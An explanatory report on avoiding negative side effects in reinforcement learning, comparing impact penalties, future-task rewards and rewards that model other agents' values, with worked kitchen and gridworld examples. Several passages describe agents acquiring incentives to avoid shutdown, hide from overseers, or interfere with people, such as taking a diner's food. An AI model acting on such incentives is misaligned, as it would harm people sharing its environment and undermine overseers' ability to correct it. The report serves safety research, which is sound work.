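# Avoiding negative side effects by modelling the preferences of other agents

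## The problem of side effects on other agents

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by reward. A designer defines a numerical score for what should happen, and the agent learns from experience which behaviour earns the highest total score. A negative side effect is a harm that the agent causes along the way because the score left something out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists such side effects first among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Some later work concerns harm to other people and machines that use the same space.

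*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained in a small simulated kitchen that it shares with several cooks. The agent's task is to make a salad, and it loses one point for every action, so it learns the shortest way to finish: open the fridge, take out the ingredients and prepare the food. It leaves the fridge door open because shutting it would take one more action and earn nothing. The remaining ingredients then spoil, and the next cook cannot make a meal.

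The fault lies in the robot's reward, which has terms for the salad and for effort but none for the fridge. The robot's learning worked, and a better learner would only have found the open-door route sooner. Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest, and that an agent optimising it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at the task. Their example is a robot that knocks over a vase in its path while moving a box across a room.

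The designer wanted a salad made within the limits of common sense but specified only the salad. Adding a penalty for open fridges would fix that one problem, but the designer would still have to think of the salt, the oven, the wet floor and whatever else a robot can spoil in a kitchen, then start again for the next building. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, gives a similar list for the box-moving robot: vases, scratched furniture and people in the way.

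### What counts as a negative side effect

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect of a plan as any change to the state of the world that results from carrying out the plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. This definition is neutral and covers many changes, most of them harmless. In this account, whether a side effect is negative depends on whom it affects. If a robot still has the screwdriver when it finishes its job, that may suit the robot, but it is bad for everyone else who needs a screwdriver.

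Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define negative side effects as those that impede the future wellbeing or agency of other agents, and this report follows their usage from here on. The *acting agent* is the agent whose behaviour someone is designing or training. The *others* are people or machines in the same environment whom the acting agent does not control. A *negative side effect* is a harmful change that the stated objective neither asks for nor forbids, and the changes of interest are those that leave others worse off or less able to act. Being less able to act is listed separately because a person can lose an ability without missing it at the time, as when someone is locked out of a workshop on a day they had no plans to use it.

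*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) uses "negative side effect" more broadly, for any undesired effect that occurs in addition to the intended ones, regardless of whom it affects. The survey includes cases from deployed machines. A self-driving car may drive through a puddle at speed and soak nearby pedestrians, which is optimal if its model accounts for travel time but not for splashing people. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and spread them around the house as it continued cleaning. Another, in South Korea, sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor.

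The same survey separates side effects from the broader problem of value alignment, which is giving a machine objectives that match human values. Poor alignment makes side effects more likely, but a well-aligned system can also cause them. For example, self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would not move. The users wanted the cars to avoid hitting things, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward and startle the birds. In the fridge example, the problem is instead a term missing from the reward, and the remedies compared below mainly address missing terms.

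### From changes in the world to the people who bear them

Economists have long called a cost that falls on someone outside the decision an externality. Helbling's *Externalities*, a primer published by the International Monetary Fund, gives the standard example of a factory that pollutes. The owner weighs the direct costs of production against the profit and ignores the harm to the neighbour near the smokestack, the medical bills and the lost tourism. The private cost is lower than the cost to society, so the factory produces too much. The salad robot is in a similar position. Shutting the door takes it one more action, and it doesn't count the spoiled food, so it leaves the door open too often.

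In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as "a proxy for the thing we really care about", which is avoiding negative externalities. They added, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

A designer who wants to avoid externalities has to measure who is worse off because of the robot, rather than how much the robot changed the world. The two measures can give different results. Wiping down a dirty counter changes the kitchen but harms nobody, while a robot that leaves with the only key shuts everyone else out despite changing almost nothing physically. The same effect can also matter more to some people than to others. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) writes "Impact is in the eye of the beholder" beside a drawing of a traffic jam, which matters a great deal to commuters who are running late and to hardly anyone else.

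Measuring externalities instead of change requires more information, because one must know who else is around and what they want or can do. Measuring change takes only a description of the world and some notion of distance between two states of it. Amodei and colleagues wrote that ideally one would understand all the other agents, including humans, and make sure not to harm their interests, but they thought practical systems with a rich enough model for this were still a long way off. They discussed the idea in a few sentences in a list of possible approaches and did not test it experimentally. Six years later, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues used it as the starting point for a method.

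### States, rewards and values

The method and its alternatives use a few concepts from reinforcement learning, where the standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. At each moment the environment is in some *state*, which includes details such as where the robot stands, what it holds and whether the fridge is open. The agent picks an *action*, such as closing the door. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and the agent receives a numerical *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In a *terminal* state, the task is over and the agent receives no further reward.

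An agent that looked only at the next reward would behave foolishly, so it adds up rewards over time. The *discount factor*, written γ and usually between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one: a reward one step later is multiplied by γ, two steps later by γ², and so on. The *value function* of a policy π gives the total an agent can expect from a state onward if it follows that policy:

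$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots \mid s_t = s\right]$$

The *Q-function*, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the same total when the agent first takes action *a*, whether or not the policy recommends it, and follows the policy afterwards. An asterisk marks the versions for an optimal policy, $V^*$ and $Q^*$.

Suppose the robot stands at the open fridge with the ingredients in its gripper. It still has to carry the food to the counter and toss the salad. Each of these two actions gives a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9.

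- If the robot walks off at once, its total is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. This is $Q^*$ for carrying.
- If it closes the door first, it pays −1 for that and then faces the same two actions one step later: −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71. This is $Q^*$ for closing.

The optimal policy takes the action with the higher Q-value in every state, so the robot walks off and leaves the door open. $V^*$ of the state is therefore −1.9, which is 0.81 higher than the Q-value of closing the door.

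The next cook can be given a value function too. If the cook needs four actions to make a meal and receives −1 for each, then with the food intact, the cook's value when the robot finishes is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729, or about −3.44. With the food spoiled, the cook never finishes and, in this model, receives −1 forever, for a value of −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10. The robot has gained 0.81 and the cook has lost about 6.56. Comparing the two assumes that a point means the same to both of them, which the mathematics does not guarantee. The robot's Q-function includes only the 0.81 because it counts no rewards after the terminal state, which is when the cook starts.

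In practice, the agent is not given these figures. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) explain in the preprint of *Be Considerate* that a reinforcement learning agent starts without complete knowledge of how the environment responds or what it rewards, so it has to explore. They use Q-learning, an algorithm that improves its estimates of the optimal Q-values from experience, without building a model of how one state leads to another. The policy can then be read directly from the estimates.

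### One learner, and others who go their own way

Most work on harm to others assumes, by design, that one agent learns while the others follow fixed policies. In the setting of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the designer can neither control the other agents nor give them incentives, and those agents act only after the learning agent has reached a terminal state. Their example is a kitchen shared by university students. Klassen and colleagues use a similar example of roommates who each cook dinner alone, knowing that somebody else will need the kitchen next.

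The reason for leaving the other agents alone is practical. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues expect that in many real settings an agent will not be able to compel humans to cooperate consistently and rationally, if they cooperate at all. This also rules out the usual remedies for externalities, two of which Helbling describes. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters for the amount of harm they do to others. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the affected parties can often reach a solution by bargaining, provided that property rights are clear, transaction costs are low and neither side knows more than the other. The robot cannot bargain with a cook who has not arrived yet, but its designer can still write the harm into the robot's own reward. This is similar in spirit to Pigou's tax and has the same difficulty, since somebody must estimate how large the harm is.

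Holding the other agents' policies fixed also keeps the problem a Markov decision process, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note in their 2021 preprint for the case where everyone acts at the same time. If a roommate's habits never change, the robot can treat the roommate as part of the environment, and the same action in the same state always leads to the same probabilities of each result. If the roommate were learning too, those probabilities would drift while the robot was still trying to estimate them. To justify studying simultaneous action, the preprint gives the example of a worker who carries a tool around for a whole shift, long after needing it, and so holds up everyone else who needs it.

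Real people don't follow a fixed policy. A cook who has found the fridge open twice will start checking it, complain, or hide food. Assuming a fixed policy leaves out these ways that people protect themselves and might correct the robot.

This arrangement differs from training a team. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several artificial agents learn to act together, and the designer usually has some control over all of them. A team can deal with side effects in ways a lone learner cannot. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that one member may be able to undo damage another has done, and they suggest a joint policy that takes side effects into account. They treat this as an open question with its own difficulties, such as working out whose action caused the damage when the feedback covers the agents' joint actions. Klassen and colleagues call their approach "deliberately single agent"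 because the acting agent does not negotiate or assume that anyone will cooperate. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) do not assume that the other agents are artificial or that anyone knows their reward functions. They rely instead on an assumption about how far the acting agent's own rewards are a guide to those of others.

### Two remedies

The older remedy is an *impact penalty*, which reduces the acting agent's reward for changing the world or its own abilities and is computed without any model of the other agents. The designer chooses a *reference state* for comparison, which may be the initial state or the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing. The new reward is $r - \beta \cdot d$, where *r* is the task reward, *d* measures how far the actual state deviates from the reference state, and β sets how heavily the deviation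 counts. Two well-known versions, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, measure the deviation by changes in the acting agent's own ability to reach states or to earn other rewards. In the kitchen, a shelf of spoiled food would count against the robot because the kitchen is no longer as the robot found it, or because the robot can no longer do things there that it otherwise could have done.

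The newer remedy gives the acting agent a model of the others and makes its reward depend on how they fare. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues supply a set of value functions that the others might have, with a probability for each. They then add to the task reward an *auxiliary reward* that depends on how good the final state is according to those value functions. A *caring coefficient* sets the weight of this term. In the kitchen, the cook's −3.44 or −10 would count towards the robot's own total. Other versions replace the value functions with the acting agent's own rewards seen from the other's position, with goals estimated from behaviour, or with a list of things the others should still be able to do. Bussmann and colleagues thought such methods would probably complement impact penalties.

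## Impact penalties that leave other agents out

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treated the two parts of an impact penalty, the reference state and the measure of deviation, as separate choices. They wrote the agent's reward at each step *t* as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action and $s'_{t+1}$ is the reference state for the same moment.

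They preferred a deduction to an outright ban because some tasks require damage. A robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a ban on irreversible actions would stop it from making one. With a deduction, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase can't outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase. This only works if β is about right, because the robot will break the vase if β is too low and stand still if it is too high.

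### Three reference states

The *initial state* is the easiest reference to use because the agent only has to remember it. It works in a room where nothing moves except the robot. Elsewhere, the penalty also counts changes the robot didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small gridworld, a simulated room divided into squares. In their sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the robot's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The robot is rewarded for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Eating the dish permanently moves the world away from its initial state, so a penalty for that deviation gives the robot a reason to take the person's food away. The penalty thus creates an *interference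 incentive*, which is an incentive to stop changes that others or nature would have made anyway.

*Inaction from the start* removes this incentive. Its reference is the state that would exist if the robot had done nothing since the beginning. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot isn't penalised for letting it happen. But this reference introduces a different fault, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Suppose a vase on the belt will fall and break unless the robot lifts it off, and the robot earns a reward for doing so. The vase breaks in the world where the robot does nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The robot does best by lifting the vase off, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt.

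Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *one-step inaction*, which at every step compares the outcome with the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The robot is penalised once, when it lifts the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. Turner and colleagues also wanted this reference state to allow for the responses of other agents, such as humans, though people appear only as processes that keep changing the world. If a roommate has already rearranged the shelves because of something the robot did, the reference state for the next comparison includes the new arrangement.

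Comparing states after a single step misses delayed damage. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it lands, it is broken in the reference state too. The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*, in which a model simulates both states forward with the agent idle in each, and the penalty compares the two futures.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that rollouts still get wrong. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase indoors unless the robot shuts the door behind it. With rollouts, the robot receives the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door, whatever it does next, so it has no reason to shut the door. A baseline of inaction from the start handles this case correctly, because the vase stays intact if the robot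 never leaves.

They therefore went back to the baseline of inaction from the start and relied on the task reward to prevent offsetting, for example by rewarding the robot at every moment the rescued vase is intact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that such a robot keeps receiving reward after it has finished the task and so has a reason to avoid being switched off. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem because some of it is desirable, such as shutting the door, while putting the vase back is not.

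Both inaction references also assume that doing nothing is harmless, but a driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a self-driving car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee on its passengers, because the coffee also spills in the crash used for comparison.

### Relative reachability

The simplest measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the reference state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

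$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs under policy π and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, $\gamma_r$ if it is one step away and 0 if it can never arrive. A penalty of $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$ then charges for moving away from the reference.

This measure hits its ceiling too early. One irreversible act makes the reference unreachable and costs the maximum of 1, after which further damage is free, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* avoids this by averaging over every state the agent might want to reach, and by counting only losses:

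$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; x_i) - R(s_t; x_i)\big)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are all the states of the environment.

A two-state version of the restaurant shows the calculation. The dish is either uneaten or eaten. If the robot does nothing, the person eats the dish at the next step. The robot can hold the dish back indefinitely, but it cannot restore an eaten dish. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the robot's reachability from the uneaten state is 1 for "uneaten" and 0.9 for "eaten". From the eaten state, it is 0 for "uneaten" and 1 for "eaten".

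- If the reference is the initial state, letting the person eat costs (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 at every step afterwards, and holding the dish back costs nothing.
- If the reference is inaction from the start, the dish is eaten in the reference too. Letting the person eat costs nothing, and holding the dish back costs (0 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.05 per step, because the robot is now one step further from the eaten state.

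Changing the reference reverses the incentive, but neither calculation includes the person's hunger. The 0.5 stands for the robot's lost ability to bring about a world with an uneaten dish.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations of reference and measure with Q-learning in several gridworlds. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe one, and averaged them over 20 runs. In the restaurant, relative reachability scored 0 with the initial state as reference, because the robot took the sushi away, and close to 1 with both inaction references. In a room where a box blocks the way and taking the short route pushes it irretrievably into a corner, relative reachability scored near 1 and the simpler measure scored 0 with every reference state.

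An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the restaurant and 0.98 in a test with the vase on the belt, so those two environments mostly test whether a penalty causes harm of its own. Only the box room tests whether a penalty prevents harm. The tests also favoured the penalties, because Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that scored best on the designer's true preferences. The agent never saw those preferences, and a designer outside the laboratory could not have written them down.

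### Attainable utility preservation

Reachability treats every state as equally worth reaching. *Attainable utility preservation* replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$ and penalises changes in how much of each reward the agent could earn. With $\varnothing$ for the action of doing nothing, Turner and colleagues define the agent's reward as

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \beta\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

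Each $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total the agent could collect if it took action *a* and then pursued only reward *i*. The numerator adds up how much the action changes these totals compared with one step of inaction. The denominator adjusts for the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards. An action that ends the episode reduces every auxiliary total to zero, so the fraction equals 1 and the penalty is β. If that action finishes the task and earns 1 point, the agent nets 1 − β, so with β above 1 it never finishes.

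The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses because Turner and colleagues wanted to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to someone switching the agent off, hiding from that person would preserve its abilities. That is a gain relative to doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding. Counting gains would also make relative reachability penalize interference more. In the two-state restaurant, the penalty for holding back the dish would rise from 0.05 to 0.55 per step. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that counting gains also increases the penalty for changes that everyone would welcome.

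Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, so the rewards carried no information about vases or people. Surprisingly, in the gridworld where they varied the number of reward functions, five random ones were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. Their explanation is that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. For example, spilled paint hampers every objective that needs a clean floor, including any that the designer forgot to mention.

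The experiments compared versions of the method in five gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary rewards and a hidden score of −2 whenever the agent caused the side effect being tested. The full method, with a perfect model that let the agent plan nine steps ahead, gave the best outcome in all five. The agent left the crate retrievable, avoided bumping into a pacing human, accepted shutdown, left the vase safe after rescuing it, and let a pallet reach the human waiting for it. A version that learned without a model failed the shutdown test. A version that used the initial state as its reference blocked the pallet, although a Q-learner with no penalty left it alone.

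### Whose abilities count

In relative reachability, the maximum runs over the acting agent's policies, and $N_\pi$ counts the acting agent's steps. In attainable utility preservation, each auxiliary total is the reward the acting agent could earn. Other people appear only in the transition probabilities, as the wind and the conveyor belt do. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) states that it neither assumes nor models the presence of another agent. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also interprets the futures these methods protect as the agent's own options.

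Protecting those options was meant to help the people who direct the agent. Turner and colleagues picture a designer who gives a factory robot a faulty reward, notices the mistake and corrects it. The correction is useless if the robot has already broken the machine it needs for the right task. A cook who shares a kitchen with a robot but never instructs it is protected only where the cook's needs overlap with the robot's abilities.

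Actions that limit what the robot can do later often limit other agents too. A broken oven, a blocked corridor or spoiled food affects everyone who would use it. In the gridworld with the pacing human, a collision removes the human from the grid. Many random rewards depend on states in which the human is present, so the collision changes what the robot could earn and the penalty discourages it. The penalty would protect a movable crate for the same reason. This overlap depends on the robot and other agents using the world in similar ways. It fails if the robot takes the only key, because the robot can still open every door while the other agents are locked out.

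### Future tasks and the default policy

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues turned the penalty into a bonus. They argued that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else later in the same place, without anyone tidying up first. The agent therefore earns an auxiliary reward for remaining able to do an unknown future task:

$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

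Each future task *i* gives a reward of 1 for reaching a particular goal state. *F(i)* is the probability of that task, which is the same for all states, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal from *s*. The factor *D(s)* is 1 in a terminal state and 1 − γ otherwise, as if the current task had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, with the next task then beginning. An older idea, rewarding the agent for being able to return to its starting state, is the special case with a single future task.

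The value function $V_i^*$ is again the acting agent's own. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues later proved that the future-task reward is a special case of a reward that includes other agents' returns.

The bonus by itself creates an interference incentive. Krakovna and colleagues define this incentive by choosing a default policy, such as doing nothing, and setting the task reward to zero. The agent has an interference incentive if some other policy then earns more auxiliary reward than the default, because the task gives it no reason to depart from the default. They prove that the bonus can create this incentive using a world with two states, which the restaurant example fits. Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1, and the two future tasks, "reach uneaten" and "reach eaten", each have probability ½.

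- While the dish is uneaten, the robot earns 0.1 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9) = 0.095 per step.
- Once the person has eaten, it earns 0.1 × (½ × 0 + ½ × 1) = 0.05 per step.
- If the robot does nothing, its discounted total is 0.095 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.545.
- If it holds the dish back forever, its total is 0.095 / 0.1 = 0.95.

The robot gains 0.405 by keeping the food from a hungry person. Shifting the task probabilities hardly helps, because with γ at 0.9 this incentive disappears only if tasks that need an eaten dish are at least ten times as likely as tasks that need an uneaten one.

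The repair filters the future tasks. Alongside the real agent, an imaginary reference agent follows the default policy from the start. When the future task begins, both set off for the goal, and the real agent earns the reward only once both have arrived:

$$V_i^*(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\right]$$

In the restaurant, the reference agent has let the person eat, so it can never reach "uneaten", and that task no longer counts toward the real agent's reward. Holding the dish back now earns 0.1 × ½ × 0.9 = 0.045 per step after the first, for a total of 0.5. Doing nothing still earns 0.545, so the robot leaves the dish alone.

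In any deterministic environment, $\max(N, N') \geq N'$, so $\gamma^{\max(N, N')}$ is at most $\gamma^{N'}$, which is what the agent would have earned by following the default. This holds for every task and step, so no policy beats the default in total. In this setting, the filtered bonus gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

The guarantee fails when events are partly random. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. The robot should let the accident happen if it occurs, and should not break the vase itself if it doesn't. But the reference agent's run has its own random events, so the person may knock over the vase in one run and not in the other.

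Suppose a future task needs an intact vase and there is no discounting. If the robot does nothing, the vase has a 0.9 probability of surviving in the real run and the same probability in the reference run, so the robot is rewarded for the task with probability 0.81. If the robot intervenes whenever the person is about to hit the vase, the real vase always survives and the probability of reward rises to 0.9, so the robot again has an incentive to interfere.

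Using the same random events in both runs would remove it, since the task would then yield reward with probability 0.9 either way. In a simulator, one can do this by fixing the random seed. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it anywhere else, and in a real kitchen nobody can rerun the evening with the roommate making the same choices. People are a main source of unpredictability in any shared space, so the proof does not cover many of the cases that matter for interference with them.

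The experiments used Q-learning in five gridworlds. In the two Soko-coin rooms, the agent has to collect coins, and it can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into positions from which it can't retrieve them. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode. "Exact" means the program computed the future-task values in full, and "approximate" means a small neural network estimated them.

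| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no filter, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, filter, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no filter, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
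| Future tasks, filter, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The filter works as the proof predicts in the restaurant and makes no difference elsewhere. Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start fails wherever the task requires something irreversible, such as picking up a coin, because the agent then loses the whole reward and has no more of it to lose by causing side effects. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the approximation used instead still allowed about a third of the side effects.

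### SafeLife

All of these gridworlds are tiny. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many living neighbours they have. Patterns can sit still, oscillate or grow chaotically. An agent moves through the grid, adding and removing cells to build patterns in marked places or clear away red ones. Green patterns around these targets do not affect the agent's reward, and most are fragile enough that a careless step destroys them.

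Measuring side effects in such a world takes care because chaotic patterns keep changing. Wainwright and Eckersley run the level for 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, do the same for a copy in which the agent never acted, and compare the average density of each cell type across the grid. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two averages, which measures how much density would have to be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other.

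They trained agents with and without a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the initial state, and tested them on 100 fixed levels of each type. In levels where only the agent causes change, the penalty made agents safer but worse at the task. When the task was to build patterns, a penalty weight of 1 reduced damage to green cells from 0.35 to 0.21 of the possible maximum and task performance from 0.48 to 0.42. A weight of 2 reduced damage to 0.13 and performance to 0.27.

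The interference incentive had a larger effect in levels with *spawners*, objects that keep producing new yellow cells at random. When the task was to clear red patterns, a penalty weight of only 0.5 raised disruption of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. The new cells counted as deviations from the initial state, so the agent destroyed the spawners. The average episode also lengthened from 131 steps to 988, close to the limit of about 1,000.

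Turner and colleagues applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife in 2020. Random rewards over billions of states would be too hard to learn, so they let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress its observations into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, the agent learned how much of this reward it could obtain after each action. It then learned the task over 3.9 million steps under the penalty, whose weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The schedule was longer for the harder building levels. The results below compare this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

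| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy static levels | higher | 27.8% |
| Clear patterns, easy static levels | about equal | about 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

An agent with the initial-state penalty damaged fewer green cells than one with the attainable-utility penalty in the harder static building levels and in the clearing levels, but in levels with spawners it usually wandered and earned nothing. That contrast is the best evidence for the attainable-utility version.

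The results also have limitations. Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same environments they had trained in, and performance appeared to depend on which set of levels the generator produced. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards made the results worse, although extra ones had helped in the small gridworlds, and the researchers could not explain why. With a heavy enough penalty, the agent stopped moving.

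SafeLife 1.0 also contains no other agents. Its green patterns have no goals, so a drop to 39% shows only that the agent disturbed fewer fragile things. Whether the same behavior would benefit a person depends on how far that person's interests are served by being left undisturbed. The gridworlds do include two humans, a diner and a pedestrian, but they follow a script, and nobody measured how well they fared.

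### Work since 2020

The methods and their main tests date from 2018 to 2020. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (October 2020) used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent meant to carry over between tasks, instead of subtracting the signal from the reward. Turner later collected the attainable-utility studies in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

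Lindner and colleagues made a more basic criticism in 2021. In a chaotic environment, almost any action, including ordinary movement, leads to a very different state from inaction. A penalty that treats all differences alike then either keeps the agent still or, at a lower weight, permits real damage along with harmless changes. In their example, it doesn't matter if a robot's movements change the weather slightly, but it matters a great deal if they cause a hurricane. To distinguish these cases, the measure needs some notion of which effects are bad, but impact penalties were supposed to work without that information.

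Several papers from 2025 and 2026 reuse parts of these penalties for other purposes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses the attainable-utility formula to supervise language-model agents, but replaces the agent's own auxiliary values with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller models. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the comparison with a reference action and subtracts from the outcome a weighted rate of harm to the person the action affects. One of its examples is surgery that leaves an early-stage patient worse off than a milder treatment would have.

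*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the two remedies in one agent. The agent measures side effects by comparing its action with doing nothing for one step, and it penalises only the losses, averaged over several value functions. It also has a theory of mind, a model of what another agent believes and wants.

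## Adding other agents' expected returns to the reward

The future-task reward depends on what the acting agent could still achieve after its current task. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues modified this reward so that the value functions may belong to other agents. The kitchen robot's total reward then depends on how well the next cook does, even if the robot itself could have managed well in the same kitchen.

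For this to work, the robot needs some information about the next cook, but it usually won't know exactly who is coming or what they want. The designer therefore supplies a finite set $\mathcal{V}$ of possible value functions, each of which gives every state of the kitchen a number for how well things will go from there, and a probability $P(V)$ for each function. The robot doesn't need a list of the other agents or their possible actions, because the value functions already take these into account.

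The members of the set may represent different people, different guesses about one person, or whole households added together. If the robot averages over the set, it treats a one-in-ten chance that the only other cook has an allergy the same as a house with ten equally likely cooks, one of whom has the allergy. A value function can also account for changes between the robot's departure and the cook's arrival by averaging over the states in which the cook might start.

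The acting agent's new reward is

$$r_{value}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \alpha_2\, F(\mathcal{V},P,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

where $r_1$ is the task reward and *F* turns the set and its probabilities into a single number. The caring coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the two parts, and the factor γ is there because the others' returns begin one step later.

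The robot receives the whole auxiliary reward on the step that finishes its task, so an open fridge doesn't reduce its reward while it is still working. This is reasonable, since the robot can shut the door at any time before it leaves, but it means the robot must be able to recognise when it has finished.

### Three ways to score the final state

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues consider three definitions of *F*:

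- Expected return: $\sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$
- Worst-case return: $\min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s')$
- Decreases only: $\sum_V P(V)\, \min\big(V(s'),\, V(s_0)\big)$, where $s_0$ is the initial state

Suppose the robot has cooked with peanuts. If it leaves the residue, nobody can use the kitchen. Cleaning takes one step and makes the kitchen usable for anyone without an allergy, while disinfecting takes two steps and makes it usable for everyone. The next cook has a peanut allergy with probability *p*, and their value is −5 if they can cook and −100 if they can't. The robot loses one point per step, both weights are 1, and there is no discounting.

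| Robot's choice | Robot's own cost | Total with expected return | Total with worst-case return, *p* above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the residue | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Clean | −1 | −6 − 95*p* | −101 |
| Disinfect | −2 | −7 | −7 |

With the expected form, disinfecting scores higher than cleaning when 95*p* is greater than 1, so when *p*, the chance of an allergy, is above about 1.05%. With the worst-case form, the robot disinfects whenever *p* is above 0. Cleaning then scores lower than leaving the residue, because it uses a step without improving the worst case.

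The 1.05% threshold depends on assigning a value of −100 to a cook who can't cook. At −1,000, the threshold would drop to about 0.1%. If the cook lost a point per step forever, with no discounting, the value would be minus infinity, and any nonzero chance of an allergy would exceed the threshold. The method requires finite values, so someone has to choose a finite penalty for a ruined dinner.

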